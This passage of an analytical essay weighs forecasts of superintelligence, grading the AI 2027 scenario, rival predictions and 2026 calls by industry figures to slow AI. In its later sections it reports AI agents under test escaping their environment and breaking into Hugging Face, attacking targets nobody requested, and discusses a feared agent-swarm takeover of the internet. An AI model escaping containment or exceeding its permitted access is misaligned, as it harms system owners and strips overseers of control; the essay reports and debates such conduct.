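Over a longer period, the record looks much more like learning than evasion. Kokotajlo's median was about 2029 in August 2021, eight years ahead, and about mid-2029 in April 2026. In between it ranged from 2027 to the end of 2030, but someone who always said "eight years" would have reached 2034 by April 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to about 2033 over roughly the same period. Some of the reasons for the changes are better than others, however. Lifland admits that he has forgotten why he changed his mind twice in 2024. In April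 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought full automation would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the change he announced for automated coding.

The group has also changed the events it forecasts. It replaced the "superhuman coder" milestone it used in 2025 with the "automated coder", which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland describes this as a somewhat lower standard, so part of the apparent advance between the two dates comes from the change of definition.

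The change made in August 2026 matters more for testing. All the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it had not thought much about this before, and that its documents implied one assumption while some forecasters made the opposite one. The new condition is clearer, and it is fair because a government halt to AI development would not show that the technology was far off. But it gives the forecasters an excuse if the date passes after a slowdown, and they are campaigning for a slowdown. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes their July proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. To keep the forecast testable, they would need to say how many months of delay each actual slowdown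 had caused, preferably before the predicted date.

### The grades for 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each quantity's actual growth rate with its growth rate in the scenario. For example, in the scenario the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the forecast pace.

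| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Annual rate of revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |
| AI assistants that book or order things go on sale but attract few users | Correct |
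| AI speeds up research by a growing factor | Well behind |

The graders reported that progress had run at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. They averaged by category, which gives between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power and would have dominated the result. The graders published both figures and preferred the lower one, which made the forecast look worse, whereas Kurzweil's grading of himself had erred in his own favour.

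If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive about 51 months after publication instead of 33, in mid-2029 rather than at the end of 2027. The graders also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on, which would move the date to mid-2030.

The lowest score, 17%, was for the speed-up of AI research, on which the whole intelligence explosion depends. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already helping, and by the end of 2025 it had only reached the level they had assumed for the beginning. An error in the starting level still makes the forecast wrong.

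The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. They grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the original model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that readers saw in April 2025. The second figure seems the fairer grade for the published forecast, since nobody outside the group could have checked the other curve at the time, though the first is better evidence of whether the model was any good.

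Most of the verbal predictions did well, but some were too easy or too vague to earn much credit. The graders pointed out that their account of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. One reader objected that they had predicted models would be updated "frequently" without saying how often that was.

### The first grades for 2026

By August 2026 the project put the pace at 70% to 90%, with about 75% as its working figure. At that speed the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the improvement came from a change in the calculation. The graders had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks and with them the failure on SWE-bench. That may be reasonable for estimating the current speed, but it makes 75% a poor measure of the forecast as a whole.

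AI 2027's section on early 2026, which covers the automation of coding, held up well, but its section on the middle of the year did not. It predicted that China's leadership would merge the country's AI research into one national effort and direct most new chips to a single site, and the graders thought they would have heard if this had happened. The scenario was about right that the best Chinese models would trail the American ones by six months; the measured gap was about seven. It was wrong to predict that a leading company would be secure against organised criminals by then. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns, where the survey the graders had chosen as a measure showed no change.

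AI 2027 predicts that at the end of 2026 the leading company will be earning $55 billion a year and worth $2.5 trillion, AI will nearly double the speed of software research, and the 80% time horizon will be about three working weeks. Revenue was ahead of the forecast when the graders discussed it at Second Thoughts. Even so, they warned in February that the year's results would probably not show whether an explosion would begin in 2027.

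### Rival forecasts

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the leading alternative to the scenario, in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI methods improve faster than people can build useful products with them, and that organisations take longer still to change how they work to use those products. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, while people stay in control and spend more of their time specifying and supervising what AI does.

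High benchmark scores can't decide between the two views, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that methods may improve quickly. Other observations can.

| Observation | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over nearly all the coding at a leading company | Algorithms improve four times as fast at first, ten times as fast three months later | Real-world testing and other bottlenecks keep progress gradual |
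| A cheap AI that can do most remote office work goes on sale | Companies almost stop hiring programmers within the month | Companies take years to reorganise around it |
| AI becomes better than people at research | People can barely follow the work, let alone direct it | People still set the goals and check the results |

The first row is the most useful because it could be observed earliest and does not require a superintelligence. If coding is fully automated and progress hardly speeds up, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about its central step. The comparison with electricity will look much weaker if progress speeds up fourfold. Slow adoption alone would count less against the scenario, since its intelligence explosion happens inside one company before the wider economy changes much.

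"Decades" is a vaguer forecast than "March 2027", and early events can refute it more easily than they can confirm it. Some sceptics have been more exact about the date. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written to put its doubts about *AI 2027* on public record, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. The date is clear, but a believer and a sceptic could easily disagree about whether either prediction had come true.

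*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who called Yudkowsky's theory unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance, and Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel adds that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, though this may be his most likely year rather than his median. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

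If no such explosion has happened by the start of 2029, the outcome will favour Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's by at least 1.6 to 1, and if one has, it will favour Kokotajlo's by at least 2.5 to 1. Neither ratio is large. The two men agreed that the difference between their probabilities matters little for what people should do now, because even a 20% chance is reason enough to plan.

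## AI company leaders and staff in 2025 and 2026: the call to act now

Kokotajlo and Erdil thought even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion was reason enough to plan for one. In 2026 people inside the AI companies made a similar case to governments, turning Floridi's third commitment, that people now alive must act, into a political demand. More than a thousand employees asked for the means to slow AI development, and the head of Anthropic asked for an actual slowdown.

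### A takeoff that has already started

The industry's best-known statement a year earlier had been much calmer. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that superintelligence was close. He said that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument about these claims on social media and said that new research might support him.

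An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape. A person falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it. The metaphor suits Altman's remark that the change so far is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". It also makes his claim that humanity has crossed such a horizon hard to test, because daily life would look the same if it hadn't.

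Altman also set a lower threshold for the event than Good or Vinge had. Good's explosion leaves human intelligence far behind and Vinge's singularity ends the human era, whereas Altman's takeoff consists of people using AI tools to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without help. Something like Altman's takeoff had clearly happened by 2025, and arguably decades before, since engineers have long used computers to design computers.

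If the singularity is already under way, nobody can test a forecast of when it will begin, but Altman gave a few dated expectations about how it will continue, and these can be tested.

| When | What Altman expected | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | AI systems that can figure out novel insights | "Will likely" |
| 2027 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world | "May" |
| 2030 | One person can get much more done than in 2020 | Firmly |
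| 2030s | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | Firmly |

The forecast for 2026 looks good so far. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites a solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow, as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. If mathematicians confirm the solution, few people will deny that it contains a novel insight. The forecast for 2027 can hardly fail, because "may" allows for either outcome and industrial robots were already welding cars long before 2025. Abundant energy is the easiest to check, since anyone can look up electricity prices and output.

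Altman also mentioned doing a decade's worth of research in a year, the tenfold speed-up that *AI 2027* dates to June 2027, but he gave no date. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", as wonders become routine, so there would be no moment when anyone could say it had failed to arrive. A long slowdown would still be evidence against his view, because he also wrote that progress will keep accelerating.

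Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was reassuring people about something that, in his view, will go badly by default. Altman wanted to solve alignment (ensuring that AI systems act on what people really want in the long run) before spreading the technology widely. But he proposed no slowdown, and ended by hoping to pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

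### What people asked for in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sounded less relaxed in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his view that humanity is entering a turbulent and unavoidable "rite of passage" that will show what kind of species it is. This comes close to saying the present generation has a special task.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures in a copy from that month. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company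 or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, treated the statement as a request to slow down. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders take the acceleration seriously, but much weaker evidence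 that they share a view of the danger. The statement has no deadline, so nobody can say when the government will have failed to respond.

Amodei (2026) asked for more in September, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could cause a catastrophe. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he argued, so "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

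His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and left Google in 2023, gave the shortest deadline. He was to speak at a closed meeting, which Stan (2026) dated to 16 September in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which relays a report by NBC News. He also told reporters, "We need to slow down."

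Hinton's one-year deadline for action runs out around September 2027, and it is harder to test than a forecast. If lawmakers do nothing and no disaster has happened by 2030, he can say that the opportunity has gone and the disaster is still coming. If they act in 2029 and the safeguards work, he will have been wrong, but it might take many years to know whether they worked. He could make the deadline testable by naming a measure that would work in 2026 but not in 2028.

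On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law that included a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for those levels.

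Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without letting China win. Yudkowsky goes further and demands a complete halt.

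### How companies and governments answered

Altman said he agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* considers neither reply a full endorsement of the plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new capabilities would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but it would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, because companies can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

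The two governments with the most influence over the pace of AI both rejected the idea. Alberto reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China's reaction is understandable because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to restrict its access to advanced chips while the Americans slowed down. The two countries did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

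On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on models, a team to verify the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. None of these checks limits how fast a company may develop AI, and nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

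On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the official reason, which is to capture "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The new term makes forecasts harder to check, because if officials already call today's chatbots super intelligence, they can't use the term to announce that a machine has surpassed humans at everything.

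Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Pragya, in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down dangerous systems, and proposals by Sanders to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. When Hinton spoke, substantive regulation had stalled in the Senate. The administration did give the accord some deadlines, according to CNA's report on a 3 December meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table lists these deadlines with other dates from the autumn.

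| Date | What people promised or expected |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The accord's signatories have an internal safety team and an external auditor |
| January 2027 | Anthropic starts training its next model, unless it extends its delay |
| 31 January 2027 | The signatories have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have held their first board reviews |
| About 1 February 2027 | A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" reports on risks and opportunities |
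| March to September 2027 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet, in Amodei's view |
| About September 2027 | Hinton's year runs out |

Most of these dates only let readers check whether people kept their promises, which is little evidence of whether superintelligence is near or dangerous. Amodei's worry about the internet is an exception because it concerns the danger. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm "could be capable" of such a takeover, so the absence of an attack would not refute him. Evaluators would have to test isolated agents for the ability. If the agents were nowhere near it by September 2027, Amodei would have been wrong about the pace.

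### The argument for a duty now

The case behind these demands has five steps.

1. Superintelligence may well arrive soon.
2. If it goes badly, nobody will be able to undo the harm.
3. What people do beforehand can make a bad outcome less likely.
4. People who can prevent an irreversible harm at a reasonable cost ought to try.
5. Only people alive before the event can prevent this one, so the duty falls on them.

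The argument does not require superintelligence to be likely soon. Suppose it has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and preparation would lower the chance that it then kills everyone by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, preparation would save eight million lives on average. But if preparation raised that chance by one point, it would lead to eight million more deaths on average. Good noticed the same problem when he wrote that it was uncertain whether his machine's value would be positive or negative.

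There is some historical reason to worry that acting now could make things worse. Good and Yudkowsky both began by urging people to build a superintelligent machine early, and both later came to think it would probably be a disaster. The claim that acting now can help is therefore weaker than it looks, because people also have to know which actions help.

Amodei defends this step by saying that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He denies that it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without really arguing for it. Careful developers can clearly lower the risk,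 but nobody knows how far, because that depends on how hard alignment is, which is also unknown.

The value of "an extra year or two" depends on the same uncertainty. Suppose AI will reach critical capability in three years, and the time needed to make it safe is equally likely to be any length up to some maximum. The table gives the chance that the safety work is finished first.

| Longest the safety work might take | No delay | Six-week delay | Two-year delay |
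|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 75% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 years | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| 30 years | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Two years make a much bigger difference if aligning superintelligent AI is fairly easy than if it is very hard, and Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how hard it is. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to do it with high confidence. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably essential.

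Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay would mean many preventable deaths. Someone who thinks the danger is small could use the same premises to argue for a duty to hurry.

### The most important century

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the argument most fully in "The Most Important Century", a 2021 blog series. He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could bring centuries' worth of inventions in a short time. Those inventions might let a civilisation spread across the galaxy and keep its values stable for billions of years, so whoever shaped that transition could determine what came after it.

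Karnofsky's forecast can be scored because he attached probabilities to dates. He put the chance of AI at least as transformative as the industrial revolution at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it has not arrived by 2036, that will barely count against him. If it has not arrived by 2060, the evidence will favour, by 2 to 1, a sceptic who was sure it would never come. If it still has not arrived by 2100, the ratio will be 3 to 1.

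His conclusion was more modest than the demands of 2026. He ended the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, because he thought it unclear what would help. He advised readers to do things that are good on almost any view and to prepare to act later. This advice makes sense for someone who is fairly confident about the stakes but unsure what to do about them.

The philosopher William MacAskill doubted the premise in his 2019 essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Humanity may have an enormous number of generations ahead, and only one can be the most influential. If there will be 10,000 centuries in all and each starts with the same chance of being the most influential, ours has a 1 in 10,000 chance. To reach even odds, we would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it is not. MacAskill also pointed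 out that later people will probably know more than we do, so altruists might do more good by saving resources for them.

Critics, among them the philosopher Toby Ord, replied that centuries should not start with equal chances. An event that ends humanity's influence over its future, such as extinction, can happen only once, and nobody who comes later can be influential. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of such an event if none has happened before. The present century is then more likely to contain it than any particular later one, because humanity might not get that far. This raises the present century's starting chance from 0.01% to 1%, which is still low, but evidence only about a hundred times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would be enough for even odds.

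Karnofsky's main evidence that the present is unusual was economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. He estimated that the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so growth has to slow long before then. This is a strong argument that we live in an exceptional era, but that era could still last dozens of centuries. Karnofsky needs his forecasts about AI to single out this century.

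If superintelligence is near and a bad outcome would be permanent, however, people now alive have a strong reason to prevent it even if this is not the most important century. MacAskill's objection applies mainly to how altruists divide their resources between the present and the future. It is also a good reason to ask for strong evidence when someone claims that everything depends on us. MacAskill has since moved closer to Karnofsky's conclusion. In a 2025 essay with Fin Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and that some preparation can't wait.

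### Speakers who profit from the belief

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's remark that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to endanger civilisation also advertises its power, and Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay as a "positioning statement".

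A second version of the objection is that regulation protects established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let established companies write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that Amodei also forgot to ask who would restrain the officials in charge. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety to build a "moat" against competitors. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so small firms would be exempt until they caught up.

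A financial motive makes a warning weaker evidence of sincerity, because the speaker might have given it anyway. Suppose a company that fears its product has a 90% chance of issuing a warning, and one that only wants attention has a 60% chance. The warning then favours sincerity by only 1.5 to 1. An act that would lose the company money, such as delaying its next model, is stronger evidence. If the sincere company would delay half the time and the other 10% of the time, a delay favours sincerity by 5 to 1.

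Anthropic has made some sacrifices of this kind. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, and the company plans to move more than a hundred others, including leaders of its capabilities work. According to Freedom Bunker, a much weaker source than Amodei's essay, Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. The same source quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

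The cost to Anthropic's investors is less obvious. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the news. Investors may have cared more about other things, or expected caution to win customers and the goodwill of regulators. Anthropic also waits only 14 days before using its own new models to help with research on future ones, although Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. The company presents these measures as experiments and has not promised to keep them.

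So the delays are moderately good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. They are not evidence that superintelligence is near or dangerous, because people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief. The objection from profit also doesn't show whether the claims are true. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, but he had published his arguments four years earlier, and joining didn't make them any better or worse. Hinton had left Google before he gave his deadline. The objection also applies to companies that refuse to slow down, since they have money at stake too.

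### Attention and present harms

Other critics complain that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In March 2023 the researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made this objection to an earlier open letter calling for a pause. They thought its signatories were worrying about imaginary minds and ignoring exploited workers, the mass theft of data and the flood of synthetic media.

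The complaint includes the factual claim that concern about a distant danger reduces concern about a present one. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This counts against the complaint as it applies to public opinion, but doesn't settle the matter for legislators or research funders, who have to choose how to use limited time and money.

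Whether the two concerns compete also depends on the remedy. Outside audits and controls that keep agents within their permitted systems would help against both ordinary cybercrime and a future superintelligence. A waiting period before AI is allowed to help build more AI would do little for a worker who has lost a job to an existing system. Amodei lists economic disruption among the risks of AI and says a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate, but most of his proposed law concerns the next models.

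Cal Newport, who earlier complained that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence, makes a stronger version of the objection. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that the belief itself causes present harm, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the intrusion at Hugging Face.

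### One intrusion, two readings

Amodei and Newport both think that the agents involved in that event did something they should not have been able to do, and that the industry needs to behave differently.

Amodei focuses on how the agents behaved. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but thinks more capable agents with the same misalignment could do catastrophic harm. Hinton called the incident a "little Chernobyl". On this reading, the incident supports Floridi's second commitment, that superintelligence threatens humanity, because it shows that an AI system can pursue a goal against its makers' wishes before it is powerful enough to defeat them.

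Newport says that millions of programmers use similar agents every day with few problems. He says OpenAI, by contrast, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and did not contain the agents properly, because it wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will get through without crashing. He expects more of the same from these companies, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

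The intrusion alone isn't enough to choose between Amodei's account and Newport's, because such an event is fairly likely under both. If its probability were 60% under Amodei's account and 50% under Newport's, it would favour Amodei's by only 1.2 to 1. Both accounts could also be true, since careless testing can explain how the agents got out without explaining why they acted as they did afterwards.

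Amodei reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the problem is wider than one reckless company. But Newport thinks the whole group of companies is reckless, and Alberto allows that the hacks may come from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Later incidents could help show whether Amodei or Newport is right, and so could comparing weaker and stronger models, which could partly test Yudkowsky's view as well. Newport's reading will look better if ordinary precautions keep working as the agents improve, and Amodei's will if they keep failing.

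Even if Newport is right that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, the agents could still do harm. One of his readers pointed out that large numbers of agents working at machine speed could exploit small flaws in banking or communications faster than people could repair them. Newport himself rejects the belief that superintelligence is near, but he still wants someone to restrain the companies now because he no longer expects them to act reasonably.

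## The charge that the belief is a faith

Newport wrote that people had come to believe in superintelligence with almost evangelical conviction. Floridi had compared the belief to a religion ten years earlier and meant it more literally. He called it "irrefutable", like all views based on faith, and in the next sentence "ludicrously implausible". He was almost as critical of the people he named "AItheists", who are certain that real machine intelligence is impossible and whom he saw as members of a rival church.

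### Conditionals and possibilities

According to Floridi, believers sometimes say that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. He agrees, but he argues that this is no reason to expect one. Humanity would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and that is no reason to expect them either.

A true conditional doesn't make its first half more likely, but it can justify a precaution if the first half is likely enough. Suppose a $10 billion safety measure would lower by one percentage point the chance that a superintelligence, if one appeared, would kill everyone. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost when the chance of a superintelligence is above about 1 in 8,000. Nobody has any reason to think the arrival of the Horsemen is nearly that likely, while most believers think superintelligence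 is far more likely than that. The dispute is therefore about how likely superintelligence is.

This arithmetic stops being useful when the probability is tiny. At one in a trillion, a large enough loss would still make the measure look worthwhile, but nobody can tell one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, or rule out an equal chance that the measure backfires. Floridi could reasonably ignore a probability like that.

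Floridi (2022) seems to accept that whether to worry about ultraintelligent machines depends on how likely they are. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he complained about experts who say that such machines are "not yet" possible or won't be for a long time. If they were right, he wrote, "we should panic. Immediately." He stays calm because he thinks such machines will never be possible. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely but gives it a 5% chance this century can't stay calm for the same reason.

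Floridi says that when the conditional isn't enough, believers argue that a superintelligence *could* develop. He replies that it could, but only in the sense that a relative you have never heard of could have died and left you $10 million. In 2022 he added Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to see. Being unable to disprove that the teapot exists is no reason to believe that it does.

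Pointing out that possibility differs from probability answers anyone who argues only that a singularity is possible, but the main forecasters gave further reasons. Good argued from what designing a machine involves, Kurzweil from the price of computing, and the AI Futures Project from the length of the tasks that AI can do. Some of those reasons are weak, but this distinction does not refute them.

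Floridi also recalls a colleague who argued that people once wrongly thought flying was impossible, so they may be wrong about true AI too. Floridi replied that the same argument could be made for anything, such as being immortal. He is right that the argument doesn't show that true AI will come, but it does give some reason to distrust a confident "never". If one in fifty of the things that experts firmly ruled out later happened, then something an expert firmly rules out should still get a probability of about 2%, which is 160 times the threshold in the example above.

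Lastly, Floridi says, believers mix faith with facts. They begin with real worries, such as job losses and drones that go wrong, and jump to the fear that their next car will have a mind of its own. He can't see how a superintelligence would evolve from the skill needed to park in a tight spot. He repeats a remark he thinks Dreyfus made, that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon.

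Job losses and faulty drones are indeed poor evidence that superintelligence is coming, because we would expect both even if it weren't. Other facts about existing systems are more relevant. For example, if AI agents could improve the training of their successors without help, that would be much more surprising if an intelligence explosion were impossible. The tree comparison also assumes that present methods have a limit. They may have one, but the comparison doesn't show where it is.

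### How a claim can be both irrefutable and implausible

Floridi's two complaints seem to conflict, because a claim that evidence makes implausible is not immune to evidence. And if no observation could lower the claim's probability, none could raise it either, since the possible changes, weighted by how likely they are, must average zero.

The belief could be both impossible to refute and implausible, like the belief in Russell's orbiting teapot. No telescope could see the teapot, so observation can't refute the claim that it exists. The claim is still implausible, because we know roughly how objects get into orbit and have no reason to think that anyone has launched a teapot. Floridi gave a similar reason for calling superintelligence implausible in 2015: "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it".

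But superintelligence becomes more plausible each time engineers learn how to build part of it, just as the teapot would become plausible if a space agency announced that it had launched one. A superintelligence would also be much easier to notice than a teapot.

"Irrefutable" therefore fits only the undated version of the claim, because no amount of waiting could strictly prove it wrong. A single machine could prove that version right and refute Floridi's "never," which waiting alone could not prove.

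By 2022 Floridi had a different explanation, writing that the belief is irrefutable because it is "unconstrained by reason and evidence". This is a complaint about believers, since a stubborn person can hold a testable claim. One therefore has to check whether it is true of each person. Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own forecast and preferred the lower of two scores, which is hard to reconcile with Floridi's description. Yudkowsky fits it better, because he names no year and can explain good behaviour by today's systems about as easily as bad behaviour.

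In the same article, Floridi loosened his definition of a believer. The first commitment in 2015 was that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, but in 2022 he changed "likely" to "likely or at least not impossible". He also wrote that true AI is not logically impossible, so on a literal reading he now accepts the first commitment.

### Proof, perception or faith

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, tried to make the charge more rigorous. Bringsjord and Bringsjord set out the argument in an abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, and Paul Bello joined them for the full chapter in 2012. "Fideism" means believing something on faith, without support from argument or observation.

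"Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic" starts with "weighty-and-unseen" claims, meaning claims that imply some momentous being or event that nobody has seen yet. One of these is the claim that the singularity will happen within about a century. The paper holds that there are only three views of what someone needs in order to believe such a claim.

| View | What a believer needs |
|---|---|
| Rationalism | A deductive proof or, in a milder version, at least one "evident" argument |
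| Empiricism | Direct perception of the being or event |
| Fideism | Nothing; one may believe without evidence or even against it |

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" rejected the abstract arguments for the singularity and noted that nobody had perceived one. It also argued that what people could perceive counted against the singularity, since a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to hold a conversation. It concluded that believers must be fideists, people who rely on faith rather than reason, which might be acceptable in religion but not in science.

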